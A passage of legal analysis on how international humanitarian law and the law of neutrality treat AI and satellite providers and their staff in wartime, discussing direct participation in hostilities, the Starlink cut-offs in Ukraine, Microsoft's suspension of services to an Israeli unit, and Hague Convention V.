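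Whether repairs count as direct participation is less clear. If the targeting system fails while aircraft are on their way and an engineer restores it so the attack can continue, the repair is closer to delivering ammunition to an active gun than to maintaining equipment. The engineer could make the same repair the next morning without participating directly in hostilities.

Some embedded staff might stop being civilians. In the ICRC's view, contractors become members of the armed forces for targeting purposes if the army gives them a continuous combat function, even without enlisting them. Most of the experts it consulted thought a state's authorisation to take a direct part in hostilities would have the same effect. An engineer who selects targets every night in a targeting cell, at the officers' request, may no longer be a civilian. They could then be attacked at any time, but would also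 have a soldier's right to fight.

An executive who signs a contract with an army, or boasts about it on television, contributes to the general war effort but does not directly participate in hostilities. Keskin Kalyon accepts that Karp's statements might show Palantir's purpose as a company, but thinks it legally problematic to attribute that purpose to each employee. Just Security's analysis of the strikes on Iran's leadership notes that even a state's civilian leaders keep their protection unless they directly participate, and it would be odd to give a company director less. An executive would lose that protection only by directing a particular operation, like the commander in the drone example. Withdrawing a service in the middle of a battle is a different kind of act, but the same criteria apply.

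### "For such time as"

In the ICRC's view, a civilian who participates directly in hostilities loses protection from attack during the act itself, during preparations that form part of it, and while travelling to and from the place where it happens. An engineer working at a keyboard makes no such journey, so the loss of protection lasts about as long as the work. Someone who selects targets from ten at night until six in the morning may be attacked during the shift but is protected again once it ends.

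In the ICRC's view, civilians who take part in hostilities regain protection from attack between hostile acts, which critics call a revolving door. The enemy may attack a sleeping soldier, but not an engineer who helped to kill its troops a few hours earlier and will do so again that night. The ICRC replies that the revolving door is "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law because it prevents attacks on people who pose no military threat at the time. It adds that an enemy cannot reliably predict what a civilian will do next.

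Under the "revolving door", civilians regain protection from attack each time they stop participating directly in hostilities. The ICRC's defence of this rule is weakest for people on a work rota, whose next act is easy to predict. The ICRC defends the rule for participation that is spontaneous, sporadic or unorganised, and an engineer's night shifts are none of these. But an engineer with a regular place in an army's targeting operation may already legally be a member of its armed forces, in which case the rule would not apply.

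The United States goes further, holding in its Law of War Manual that civilians who repeatedly participate in hostilities do not regain protection from attack between those acts. Schmitt agrees. An enemy that adopted this view could attack a Palantir engineer who participates repeatedly, even at home with family on a day off. Keskin Kalyon supports the stricter time limit on the loss of protection because the consequences of a mistake are so severe.

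An attacker could easily mistake which engineers are taking a direct part in hostilities, because one preparing a strike and one organizing hospital supplies may sit in the same office and use the same software. When in doubt, an attacker must presume that a civilian is protected, so an army needs to know what an individual engineer is doing, and when, before attacking that person.

### Employees inside a building that is a target

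The ICRC gives the example of a civilian driving a lorry of ammunition from a factory to a port. The lorry is a military objective but the driver is not, so an attacker must count the driver's probable death when assessing proportionality. The experts the ICRC consulted agreed on the same answer for a munitions factory, which an enemy may bomb, though it may not attack the workers on their way home.

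The same reasoning applies to data centres. If 40 technicians are on duty in a server hall that has become a military objective, an attacker must count all 40 as civilians, even if their employer has a contract with an army. If two of them are directing drones at that moment, the number falls to 38.

Iran renewed its threats in November 2026. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the country could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by attacking US-linked data centres in the Middle East if Washington ordered new strikes. An attack meant only to cause such a crisis would be unlawful, because there would be no military gain to weigh against the deaths of the staff.

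### P's six engineers and its staff at home

In the example, six of provider P's engineers sit with the targeting staff of state A, which is at war with state B. Suppose one manages user accounts, two train officers and one tunes prompts for the whole front. The last two work nights, running the model over drone images and sending coordinates to the artillery.

The first three are protected civilians. The prompt engineer is too on the ICRC's view, but not on Keskin Kalyon's broader argument about campaigns, and perhaps not under the US Manual. The two on the night shift meet all three criteria for direct participation. If they are still civilians, B may attack them during their shifts and, on the American view, between shifts as well. If A's army has in effect made them part of its forces, B may attack them at any time.

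If B captures the two while they are still civilians, it can try them for taking part in the fighting, even if they are prisoners of war because A authorised them to accompany its army. If they have become members of A's armed forces, B may not punish them merely for fighting. Joining A's targeting work more fully therefore reduces their protection from attack but increases their protection from prosecution.

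B may also shell the headquarters, which is a military objective whoever works there. When weighing the expected civilian harm of an attack during the night shift, B would have to count the other four engineers if they were in the building, but not the two working on targets or any of A's officers. Four expected deaths would rarely be excessive compared with the advantage of destroying a targeting headquarters. The four engineers' legal protection from direct attack therefore does little to keep them safe while they remain in the building.

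P's staff in state N are much safer. Its researchers, technicians and executives there are not direct participants, for the same reasons as their counterparts elsewhere. But an on-call engineer in N who joins the night shift by video and checks the coordinates for a particular strike does the same work as colleagues at the front, and the three criteria for direct participation do not depend on distance. B could lawfully attack that engineer only if it also had a right to use force in N.

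P can avoid most of this by how it assigns work. If A's own officers run the model and decide what to do with its output, P's staff can install it, teach it and repair it between operations without taking a direct part in hostilities. They would be safer still if they worked outside the headquarters building.

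## Refusing, suspending or altering access

A provider can also affect a war by withholding its product. If an army sorts its drone images with a company's model and the company closes the account during a battle, the army may lose ground. Employees who help the army of state A risk attack by A's enemy, state B, while employees who hamper A's army could lose their protection from attack by A, their company's own customer. The ICRC's three criteria for direct participation (military harm, direct causation, and a design to help one side by harming the other) apply in both situations.

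### Refusal and interference

The main authority on refusal is page 49 of the ICRC's Interpretive Guidance, under which a civilian does not harm a party's military operations "simply because" the civilian's conduct "fails to positively affect them". Its example is someone who refuses to work for a party as an informant, scout or lookout. The refusal falls below the threshold of harm "regardless of the motivations underlying the refusal", so refusing out of sympathy for the enemy is treated the same as refusing out of fear.

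This helps a company that turns an army down, like the scout in the example, who never took the job. The case is harder for a company that has run an army's software for two years and then stops, because the army has organised its work around the software. The general wording is broad enough to cover that company, but the ICRC does not discuss such a case.

On page 48, the ICRC lists conduct that reaches the threshold, including sabotage, unarmed activities that disturb communications or logistics, and "denying the adversary the military use of certain objects, equipment and territory". Read literally, that last phrase describes a satellite company switching off a soldier's terminal. Electronic interference with military computer networks can also reach the threshold.

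The two pages are consistent if harm means leaving an army worse off than it would be without the civilian's help. Suppose A's analysts can check 60 drone images an hour by hand and 600 with provider P's model. If P refuses the contract, they still check 60. If P's engineers break into A's own computers and delete the images, they check none. Suspending a running service falls between these cases, because it cuts A's rate from 600 to 60, the rate it would have had without P. But if A has meanwhile sent most of its analysts to the front, the rate may fall to 10 until it can recall them.

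A provider would be unwise to rely on this reading alone. *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D'Cunha et al., 2025) reports that experts worried about how low the threshold is for digital acts, since almost any disturbance of an army's communications could count. A commander whose systems go down during a battle will call it harm. The other two criteria therefore matter more.

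In assessing direct causation, the ICRC treats economic sanctions and the seizure of a party's financial assets as causing only indirect harm. Ending a supply contract is similar, because it weakens the army only by stopping deliveries. The comparison is weaker for a service in live use. An army whose fuel deliveries stop can keep fighting with the fuel it has, but a drone that loses its link is blind at once, so cutting the link probably causes the harm directly.

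The remaining criterion is belligerent nexus. In the ICRC's example, refugees who crowd a road and hold up an army lack this nexus, but civilians who block the same road so that insurgents can withdraw have it. The two cases are treated differently because the purpose of the act differs, even though the army is equally delayed.

### Starlink over Crimea and Kherson in 2022

In September 2022 Ukraine planned a drone attack on Russian warships at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Elon Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote a year later that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable its coverage there. Musk replied that there had never been any coverage in Crimea and that he had turned down a request to provide it. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed, according to the Reuters investigation in Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025).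 Axios' *Ukraine slams Musk for withholding internet service for attack on Russian navy* (2023) also describes a denied request. The Irish Times (2026), carrying a *Financial Times* report, still reports that Musk cut off access.

Musk said he refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", according to Espreso's *Violation of U.S. sanctions*. The article's headline also cites American sanctions as a reason.

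On the corrected account, Ukraine had no service at Sevastopol and asked for it, and Musk's company SpaceX refused. The ICRC gives the similar example of a civilian who refuses to act as a scout. Such a refusal does not reach the threshold of harm, so it does not matter which side it helps. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, charged that Musk's "interference" had let the Russian fleet go on firing missiles at Ukrainian cities (Fortune, 2023). He may have been right about the missiles, but declining to switch a service on is not interference in the ICRC's sense of the word.

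Ukraine's latest request raises the same issue. It wants to use Starlink on drones that would hunt ballistic missile launchers up to 200 kilometres inside Russia, and in July 2026 President Zelensky asked President Trump to raise this with Musk. Musk had not agreed by late August, according to The Irish Times. People may die if he refuses, because Ukraine is short of Patriot interceptors, but he would still only be declining to provide a service.

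The Reuters investigation was mainly about a different event, on or around 30 September 2022, when Ukraine was trying to retake the Kherson region. Three people familiar with the order said that Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in Kherson and other areas, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connections, and artillery units that relied on Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official said that the encirclement of a Russian position at Beryslav failed as a result, though Ukraine later took the town. A few months before the report appeared, Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing." SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without identifying an error.

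*The Illusion of Sovereignty* (Andreichyn and Demediuk, 2026) gives a third version, in which assault troops lost their connection when they crossed a line into occupied territory. It attributes the loss to geofencing, a software limit on where terminals work. Demediuk coordinated Ukraine's cyber defence during the invasion.

The difference between these versions matters legally. If the line was already there when the troops reached it, SpaceX had only declined to extend its service, as in Crimea, whereas if someone switched off working terminals, the army lost a service it was using in battle. The artillery's trouble fits the Reuters version better, because long-range guns fire from well behind the leading troops and would be less likely to cross such a line.

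If the Reuters account is right, the order probably meets the first two criteria, so the answer depends on its purpose. The sources believed that Musk feared Ukrainian advances would provoke nuclear retaliation. If he meant to halt the advance, the order's purpose was to make a Ukrainian operation fail, even though his motive was to avoid nuclear war. That would resemble the road blocked to let insurgents withdraw. If he meant only to keep SpaceX out of an escalation, he was withdrawing his company's help. Reuters could not establish what prompted the order, and any doubt counts in the civilian's favour. Of the real cases, this one comes closest to a hostile act by a provider against its own customer.

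The same reasoning would apply to the engineers who carried out the order. Following an instruction from the head of the company would not have protected them, since even being forced to act does not protect a person.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli intelligence unit is a much clearer case. On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported claims that the Israeli army was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls gathered by mass surveillance. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) opened a formal review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said that its standard terms of service prohibit such use.

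Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in a letter, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense. According to the letter, Microsoft made the decision after opening the review on 15 August. SC Media dates the announcement to 25 September. Smith does not name the unit, but *The Guardian*'s reporting, which SC Media summarises, identifies it as Unit 8200, an elite cyber and surveillance force.

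Accounts differ on what Microsoft's review established. SC Media, relaying the Associated Press, reports that the review confirmed mass surveillance of Palestinians. Smith says only that it found evidence for "elements" of *The Guardian*'s reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The investigators read Microsoft's own business records and did not open the customer's files, so they could not have known what the recordings contained. A provider that keeps a promise not to open customers' files will often have to enforce its terms on indirect evidence.

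A senior Microsoft executive gave the ministry notice late in the previous week, according to *The Guardian*'s report as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The unit had apparently moved its data by then. Sources told *The Guardian* that it did so in early August and planned to use Amazon's cloud, as GeekWire recounts. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

Microsoft's cut-off was not direct participation in hostilities. The military harm was probably small because the unit had warning and had already moved its data, although the Associated Press linked Azure to AI systems behind air strikes in Gaza. More importantly, Microsoft was enforcing a rule that it says it applies in every country, and the act was not designed to help Hamas. The same test applies even though Hamas is not a state, because the ICRC gives direct participation one meaning in all armed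 conflicts. Many protesters wanted Microsoft to break with the Israeli army entirely because of the war in Gaza. Even if their pressure influenced the company, that would be a motive and would not change the purpose of the act.

### Cutting off Russian terminals in 2026

SpaceX's measures against Russian troops are harder to classify because it took them together with Ukraine. Starlink was never officially on sale in Russia. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, reports that Russian units obtained terminals through third countries, registered to front men. The units used them for internet access and to relay drone video. By the end of 2025, Russia was also fitting them to drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the lines.

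At the end of January 2026, Ukraine detected a Russian drone using Starlink and contacted SpaceX, according to The Record. Neither officially disclosed the emergency measures that followed. On 1 February, Musk wrote that the steps against unauthorised Russian use seemed to have worked, TechSpot reports. A day later, Ukraine's defence minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "whitelist" of approved terminals, according to The Insider. SpaceX then began disabling every terminal in Ukraine that was not registered with either the army's communication platform or a civilian portal. Terminals also stopped working above 90 kilometres an hour, to prevent their use on Russian attack drones.

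A source in Ukraine's General Staff said the shutdown had damaged Russian command and reduced assaults in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Kolomychenko expected slower communications and poorer coordination but no collapse, because Russian troops still had radios and fibre-optic cables. The effects described in either account would meet the first criterion.

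SpaceX and Ukraine explained the measures differently. Musk said that Starlink's terms "do not allow for offensive military use", according to Newser's *Musk's Starlink Cut Leaves Russian Forces Scrambling*. This explanation is weak because SpaceX lets Ukraine attack with Starlink-equipped drones inside Ukrainian territory. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror* describes the whitelist as a government initiative that the ministry carried out with SpaceX, and quotes Fedorov on the need to "deny the enemy technological advantages". Russia could use that quotation to argue that the whitelist has a belligerent nexus.

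There are two good reasons to think SpaceX's measures were not direct participation in hostilities. First, the terminals worked only because SpaceX carried their traffic, and it had never agreed to carry Russia's. Cutting them off was a refusal of service, and the ICRC holds that refusals do not meet the threshold of harm, even when the reason is partisan. Second, some of the measures protected civilians. Days before the block, a Russian drone strike on a passenger train had killed at least five people. Stopping such drones would not count as direct participation, just as repelling an unlawful attack on a hospital's records does not.

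The second reply does not cover everything SpaceX did, because the whitelist also cut off the ordinary communications of Russian frontline units, which Ukraine could lawfully attack. Only the first reply covers those communications, and it is probably enough. It would be less convincing if SpaceX's engineers had disconnected particular drones on their way to military targets as Ukrainian officers identified them, because the engineers would then have been doing the work of an air defence crew. There is no public evidence that they did this, and even if they had, Russia would still have needed a right to use force in the United States to attack them there.

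If provider P serves warring state A and blocks its enemy B, that does not by itself amount to direct participation. Serving A harms B only indirectly, and refusing to serve B is not harm in the legal sense. Neither act is direct participation, and that does not change when the same company does both. It would be different if P blocked B's accounts at the time of A's attack, as part of A's plan. The law of neutrality governs whether P's home state must treat both sides alike.

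### Five things P could do to A

In the example, P supplies its language model to A's army, which is at war with B. The table shows how the three criteria apply to five steps by P's staff.

| Step by P | Harm to A's military operations | Direct cause | Designed to help B against A | Direct participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining the contract before the war | No | Does not arise | Does not arise | No |
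| Suspending A's account in mid-battle for breach of terms | Probably | Probably | No | No |
| Blocking use in one area | Only if A already had service there | Probably | Only if P draws the boundary for B's benefit | Usually no |
| Making the model refuse targeting tasks, without notice | Probably | Probably | Only if P times or aims the change to help B | Usually no |
| Secretly degrading outputs to help B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

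Declining the contract is safe even if P's directors say publicly that they hope B will win, and even if no other company could have done the work.

A suspension for breach of terms is more open to dispute, since A will suspect a pretext. Suppose that P's terms require an officer to review every target, and P learns on the third day of an offensive that A has dropped the review. If P closes the account that afternoon, the discovery explains the timing. The suspension would look more like a pretext if P had known for months and acted only on the morning of B's counter-attack, or if P had let other armies that broke the same rule keep their accounts. Even a suspension that breaches P's contract is not a hostile act for that reason, so A can sue P for damages but gains no right to attack P's staff.

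Blocking one area can be a refusal, a precaution or an act of war, depending on how P draws the boundary. If P excludes a district because it contains a nuclear power station, any protection this gives B's troops there is a side effect. If P redraws the boundary every evening to match B's positions, so that A cannot plan attacks on them, the changes show that the exclusion is designed to protect B's troops, and P's staff would meet the third criterion whatever reason they gave.

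An unannounced update that makes the model refuse targeting tasks is a partial withdrawal. The officers see the refusal and can go back to checking images by hand, though they lose time finding out. The lack of an announcement proves little on its own, because companies adjust filters constantly, and the earlier refusals of prompts from American health officials came from general safeguards not aimed at them. It also matters where the update runs. On its own servers, P is changing its own product, but if P hides the refusal in a routine update for a closed military network, its staff are altering software on A's computers by deceit, which is much closer to the electronic interference discussed on page 48. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic would do something similar, though the company denied that it could.

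Secretly degrading the model's outputs is sabotage. Suppose the model keeps answering but shifts the coordinates of B's guns by 300 metres. A's analysts still process 600 images an hour, but A's artillery now shells empty fields, so A is worse off than if it had never used the model. The harm is direct even though an officer passes on each coordinate, because the false data enters a strike already under way and makes it miss. The harm need only be likely, so P's engineer is participating even if an officer catches the error. A single wrong coordinate is enough, even if B doesn't know that anyone is helping it.

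Some people involved in such a scheme would keep their protection. An employee who releases the update in good faith is like the driver who does not know about the bomb in the vehicle. An engineer who secretly stops the model from recommending a strike on a functioning hospital, which A has no legal right to attack, is defending civilians against unlawful violence. The engineer loses protection if the changes also shield B's lawful targets.

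It is less clear how long the saboteur can lawfully be attacked, because a corrupted model may go on giving wrong answers for weeks. For operations with delayed effects, Greipl and colleagues report general agreement that a civilian may lose protection when starting the operation. Many experts would limit the loss to the time when the civilian controls how the operation unfolds. On that view, an engineer who releases the update and can no longer alter it would soon regain protection, but one who adjusts the errors every night would not.

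In practice, A would struggle to prove any of this. Language models make mistakes on their own, so a run of bad coordinates may come from a fault. A must presume that P's engineers are protected unless it has better evidence. It can also stop using the model, which is easier than resorting to violence. For the same reason, bombing the data centre that produces the false answers would hardly give A a definite military advantage.

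### Intent, notice and coordination

The word "intent" can mislead here because it covers both motive and purpose. Closing A's account only ends P's help, even if P's chief executive loathes A's government. An engineer who falsifies coordinates is a participant, even if the motive is to shorten the war, because the falsification is designed to make A's attacks fail. Evidence of purpose has to come from observable facts, such as whom a restriction covers, when it begins and whether P applies the same rule to other customers.

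Failing to give notice does not by itself make a provider a participant, because notice is not one of the criteria. But notice reduces the harm. In the earlier example, a week's warning would let A recall its analysts before the service ended, so the army would fall back to 60 images an hour instead of 10. Notice also removes any deception. P's suspended account is like a lookout who resigns, since the army can see the gap and send someone else. Its corrupted model is like a lookout who stays at his post but keeps quiet about an approaching column, so the army believes the road is clear.

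An ordinary suspension can become a hostile act if P coordinates it with B. If P's engineer closes A's account at four in the morning at the request of B's commander, because B's brigade will cross a river then, the engineer is carrying out an integral part of B's attack. The passage P might cite, which treats refusal as harmless "regardless of the motivations", concerns a civilian who declines to help one side, whereas this engineer is helping the other side to attack.

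Contact with B does not by itself make P part of B's operation. P might tell both governments on the same day that it will stop serving armies at the end of the month. B could plan around the date, but P would not have joined B's operation. A private warning to B alone would be more suspicious, and one that gave the exact hour would be useful military intelligence.

### Suppliers that can decide battles

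Critics object that these distinctions miss the real problem, which is that a company supplying something an army cannot replace affects the outcome whether it serves, refuses or switches off. Andreichyn and Demediuk call this a "de facto veto" over a sovereign state's military operations. They attribute many Ukrainian casualties to the loss of Starlink in autumn 2022, and argue that the geographic limit on coverage had the same effect on Ukrainian troops as enemy jamming. They also stress that Ukraine had no defence procurement contract with SpaceX, though Kolomychenko mentions a formal agreement between Musk and Kyiv that year.

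The factual claim is strong, but the effect on a battle is not the legal test. Munitions workers keep their protection although no army can fight without ammunition. Conversely, the ICRC counts one of several lookouts at an ambush as a direct participant even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. By the same reasoning, P does not commit a hostile act by refusing service, even if A loses a province as a result, but it does commit one by giving A a false coordinate, even if A wastes only one shell.

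If participation in a war between states A and B were judged by its effect on the fighting, a dominant supplier would have no safe choice. Serving only A would decide the battle for A, and B could attack the supplier's staff, while refusing A would decide it for B, and A could attack them. Serving both sides would favour whichever army made better use of the product. The engineers would lose their protection from attack because their employer had no competitors, whatever they did.

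The military effect of a provider's services affects whether its property may be attacked, but only while that property is serving an army. The more state A depends on a data centre, the greater the military advantage its enemy, state B, gains by destroying it. Refusing to serve A does not expose the data centre to attack by A in the same way, because withholding service from A does not in itself contribute to B's military action.

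Andreichyn and Demediuk propose a remedy that fits this division. They want governments to bind critical digital suppliers as they bind arms contractors, with enforceable penalties for unilaterally withdrawing a service during active operations, and to invest in alternatives of their own. Under such a contract, a provider that cut off an army during a battle could owe large damages. Its engineers would still be civilians whom the army could not lawfully attack, unless they had cut the service as part of the enemy's operation.

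## Neutral states and neutral companies

A company may favour one side in a war without making its staff lawful targets, but its home state may still have duties to the side the company turned away. The law of neutrality governs the duties that warring and neutral states have to each other during an international armed conflict. Hague Convention V, the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), was written with telegraph cables, radio stations and arms dealers in mind, and AI services have something in common with each.

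### The duties of a neutral state

Article 1 makes the territory of a neutral state inviolable. Articles 2 to 4 forbid belligerents to move troops or supply convoys across it, to set up or use certain military radio stations there, and to form fighting units or open recruiting offices there. Article 5 forbids the neutral state to allow any of this on its territory. If the neutral state uses force to defend its neutrality, Article 10 bars the belligerent from treating that as a hostile act.

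The rules on trade are much looser. Under Article 7, a neutral state need not prevent the export of arms, or of "anything which can be of use to an army or a fleet", for either side. Under Article 8, it need not stop belligerents from using telegraph or telephone cables or wireless equipment, whether the state or a private company owns them. If the neutral state does restrict either kind of dealing, Article 9 requires it to apply the restriction impartially to both sides. It must also ensure that private owners of cables and wireless equipment observe the same obligation.

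Article 6 of Hague Convention XIII, the companion treaty on naval war, forbids a neutral power to supply warships, ammunition or other war material to a belligerent, "directly or indirectly". *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective* (Tang, 2026) argues that the rule also applies on land. So a neutral government may let its arms makers sell shells to a country at war, but may not send shells from its own depots.

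An impartial rule may still hurt one side far more than the other. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (Cordey and Kohler, 2021) describes how the United States, neutral in 1914, banned unneutral radio messages from its territory and barred senders from using codes. The ban covered all belligerents, in line with Article 9. But Britain had cut Germany's only transatlantic cable and could still send secret messages by cable, so the ban mainly hurt Germany. In 1916 President Wilson tried to correct this by letting the German embassy send coded messages over the American cable. Britain was tapping that cable and deciphered a telegram in which Germany promised to support Mexico in recovering territory from the United States.

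### Which states the rules bind

Hague Convention V applies only if every belligerent is a party to it, under Article 20. Britain and Italy never ratified it, according to the editors' note to *Hague Convention (V) on Neutral Powers in case of War on Land* (1907), so it does not apply as a treaty to any war in which either fights. The United States ratified it in 1909, according to its official text, *Convention between the United States and other powers* (1907). Iran signed but did not ratify it, and Israel is not a party, so the treaty itself does not govern the war that began in February 2026.

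According to Tang, most writers hold that the two Hague conventions on neutrality largely wrote down customary rules that already bound all states. On that view, the rules bind the United States, Israel, Iran, Russia and Ukraine, as well as the states that are not fighting, whatever each has signed. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 1996 that the principle of neutrality, "whatever its content", applies to all international armed conflicts, subject to the UN Charter. That wording leaves room to argue about how much of the 1907 law survives.

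Neutrality law covers only wars between states. Microsoft found that Israel's defence ministry had used cloud storage in the Netherlands. Whether the Dutch government had any duty as a neutral state over that storage depends on which war the storage served. Israel's war with Iran is between states, but lawyers disagree about whether its war in Gaza is.

### Neutral persons

Under Article 16, the nationals of a state that is not taking part in a war are neutral persons. Under Article 17, they can no longer rely on their neutrality if they commit hostile acts against a belligerent or acts in favour of one, particularly by enlisting in its army. Article 18 excludes two kinds of help from "acts in favour". The first is supplies and loans, as long as the supplier or lender does not live in the other side's territory or territory it occupies, and the supplies do not come from there. The second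 is services in police or civil administration.

A Swiss dealer in Zurich who sells rifles to the army of state A therefore remains neutral in A's war with state B. If the same dealer lives in B's capital, or ships the rifles from a warehouse there, the exception does not apply.

Article 17 limits the penalty for losing neutrality by forbidding B to treat the dealer more severely than it could treat a national of A for the same act. B may not attack a citizen of A for selling rifles to A's army, because the seller is a civilian who contributes to the war effort without taking a direct part in hostilities. The Swiss dealer has the same protection, though B may be able to intern the dealer or seize the rifles, as it could with an enemy national. A neutral who directs artillery fire is a lawful target because of that act, as a citizen of A would be.

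The wording of these articles suits human beings, who live somewhere and can enlist. The convention deals with companies only as owners of cables, wireless equipment and railway stock. So there is no "neutral company" status for a provider to lose.

Suppose in the example that all six of provider P's engineers at A's headquarters are nationals of N, P's home state. P's sales staff in N supply A from outside B's territory, so they remain neutral. The engineers at headquarters provide a service, and Article 18 exempts only services in police work and civil administration. Even the engineer who manages user accounts is probably acting in A's favour and can no longer claim neutrality, though B still may not target that engineer. The two who send coordinates to the artillery at night commit hostile acts, so they lose their neutrality and, while they are sending coordinates, their protection from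 attack.

N does not breach its duties by letting the six employees leave. Under Article 6, a neutral state is not responsible for people who cross the frontier separately to offer their services to a belligerent. Employees travelling under one company contract are not quite individual volunteers, but they are also not the "corps of combatants" that Article 4 prohibits. N would have to stop A if it opened an office in N's capital to recruit software engineers into A's army.

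### Supply, communication or military service

Whether N must treat A and B alike over AI depends on how the law classifies model access. The easiest case is a copy of the model's weights that P delivers to A's army. Article 7 lets N allow the sale because the weights are of use to an army. P may also refuse to sell to B, because N's duty under Article 9 to supervise private companies covers only the owners of cables and wireless equipment.

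If model access resembled a telephone line, N would still not have to stop it, but that duty to supervise would apply. Cordey and Kohler take the duty to mean that the neutral state must ensure impartial access to privately owned infrastructure, so N would be in breach if it let P serve A and refuse B. On a narrower reading, private owners must only apply the state's own restrictions evenly. This fits the grammar of Article 9 better, since "the same obligation" refers back to measures "taken by a neutral Power". The broad reading fits the article's purpose better, because a private cable company that carried only one side's messages in wartime could do as much harm as a government ministry that did the same.

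A model that receives drone images and returns a list of suspected guns does work closer to an analyst's than to that of a telephone cable, which delivers the sender's words unchanged. Only the network that carries the images is a communication service.

The dispute about Article 9 therefore matters more for SpaceX than for AI companies. SpaceX serves Ukraine's army but has cut off Russian troops, and on the broad reading the United States should have made it treat both alike. One defence is the Swiss government's position that satellites in outer space lie outside the law of neutrality. A weaker defence relies on Robert Kolb and Richard Hyde, whom Tang quotes, who hold that a neutral state need not equalise trade that was already unequal before the war. But SpaceX began serving Ukraine only because of the invasion.

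Some uses of a model look more like military intelligence. During the First World War, two Swiss colonels regularly passed their army's daily intelligence bulletin to Germany and its allies, and a Swiss military court found that this breached neutrality. The US Navy's handbook treats any transmission of military information to an opposing belligerent as inconsistent with neutral duties. But the colonels were officers of the neutral state, and P is a private company. N would be doing what the colonels did if its intelligence service ran P's model on its own satellite pictures and sent the results to A.

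The meaning of "war material" also matters for N's own conduct. Switzerland's War Material Act covers equipment that is designed or modified specifically for combat and that civilians do not generally use. This definition excludes a general-purpose chatbot but probably includes a version trained only to pick out artillery. Tang prefers to judge an item by its effect on the war, and would include intelligence, malware and AI targeting tools. Under that test, a general-purpose chatbot is war material when A's gunners depend on it but not when A's payroll office does.

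Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt, by contrast, liken malware to communication rather than to weapons, partly because a neutral state is unlikely to notice it passing through its networks. Tang replies that the difficulty of enforcing a duty does not affect which items the duty covers, which seems right. Still, a government can apply the Swiss definition before it hands anything over, while Tang's test depends on how the army later uses the model.

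A private sale of model access fits best under Article 7. The 1907 drafters wrote about exporting goods, not services, but they meant to let private commerce with belligerents continue, and hosting a model for a foreign customer is ordinary commerce for an AI company. The location of the servers raises a separate problem.

### A cloud region reserved for a foreign army

Article 3 forbids belligerents to set up a wireless station "or other apparatus" on neutral soil to communicate with their forces. They also may not use a station they set up there before the war if it serves "purely military purposes" and is closed to the public. The convention requires the neutral state to prevent both. According to Cordey and Kohler, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies the article to computer networks. Austria repeated the article almost word for word in its 2024 statement on cyber activities, which CCDCOE's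 *Neutrality* reproduces.

Article 3 does not cover the shared cloud region in state H, where A's army uses 5 per cent of the computing. A cloud company built the region for commercial reasons, and banks and shops can also rent machines there.

Suppose instead that the cloud company builds a separate hall in H during the war, closed to the public and used only by A's army for military purposes. It is doubtful whether A has "erected" the hall, since a private company owns the building. But if A ordered the hall, pays for it and decides what runs there, A should not escape the rule by hiring a contractor. Whether the hall is for "communicating" depends on its use. It is if it receives images from A's troops and sends back targets. If its machines only train a model, whose weights A then copies and takes home, the hall is not used to communicate with any forces and Article 3 probably does not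 apply.

The Czech Republic's 2024 position is broader and would settle both doubts against H. Under it, a neutral state may not allow a belligerent to use any cyber infrastructure on its territory, or establish new infrastructure there, for military purposes. The position exempts public, openly accessible networks such as the internet, as long as the use does not harm the neutral state. It is unclear whether a commercial cloud is such a network. Anyone can open an account, but renting a machine for months is different from sending data through a cable. In Costa Rica's view, a neutral state may not knowingly let belligerents use its infrastructure for "hostile purposes", but use solely for communication is exempt. Under that rule, H might have to act even over the army's 5 per cent if it knew that A was choosing targets there.

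This creates a conflict with the rules on targeting. Keeping an army's computing in a separate building protects other customers from attack, but Article 3 is aimed at that kind of separate building. If the army shares machines with civilians, H is safer under neutrality law but the civilians are more exposed to attack. A can avoid the conflict by putting the hall in its own territory.

### Exports that need a licence

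Article 7 is based on the idea that private trade is not the government's concern. Today many governments require a licence to export weapons and some advanced technology, so an official has to approve the export. That approval does not necessarily mean that the state itself is supplying the goods.

Tang comes close to this conclusion. Tang argues that a state must be involved in some way to breach the ban on supply, but that "mere approval" can be enough because supplying something can mean making it available. Yet Tang also accepts that licensing does not in itself show partiality, and concludes that the answer depends on the military impact in each case. If approval alone could amount to supply, Article 7 would protect almost no arms sales, even though it mentions arms by name.

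Article 9 offers a better solution. It assumes that neutral states will sometimes restrict the exports that Article 7 allows, and requires only that they do so impartially. Licensing is such a restriction, so Article 7 still applies under a licensing system, but the government has to apply the same criteria to both belligerents. N breaches Article 9 if it lets P sell targeting software to A because A is a friend, but refuses a licence for sales to B because B is fighting a friend. If N had already refused B such licences for years before the war, it can rely on Kolb and Hyde's view that existing differences in trade may continue, unless the imbalance is so extreme that the other side has no chance to trade on equal terms.

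Much AI needs no licence. If A's army opens an account with P, N has taken no measure that could be partial, and Article 7 applies as the drafters intended. That changes if N's defence ministry arranges the contract, pays for it or tells P which tools to provide. The ministry would then be supplying A through P, and the word "indirectly" in the naval convention covers such supply.

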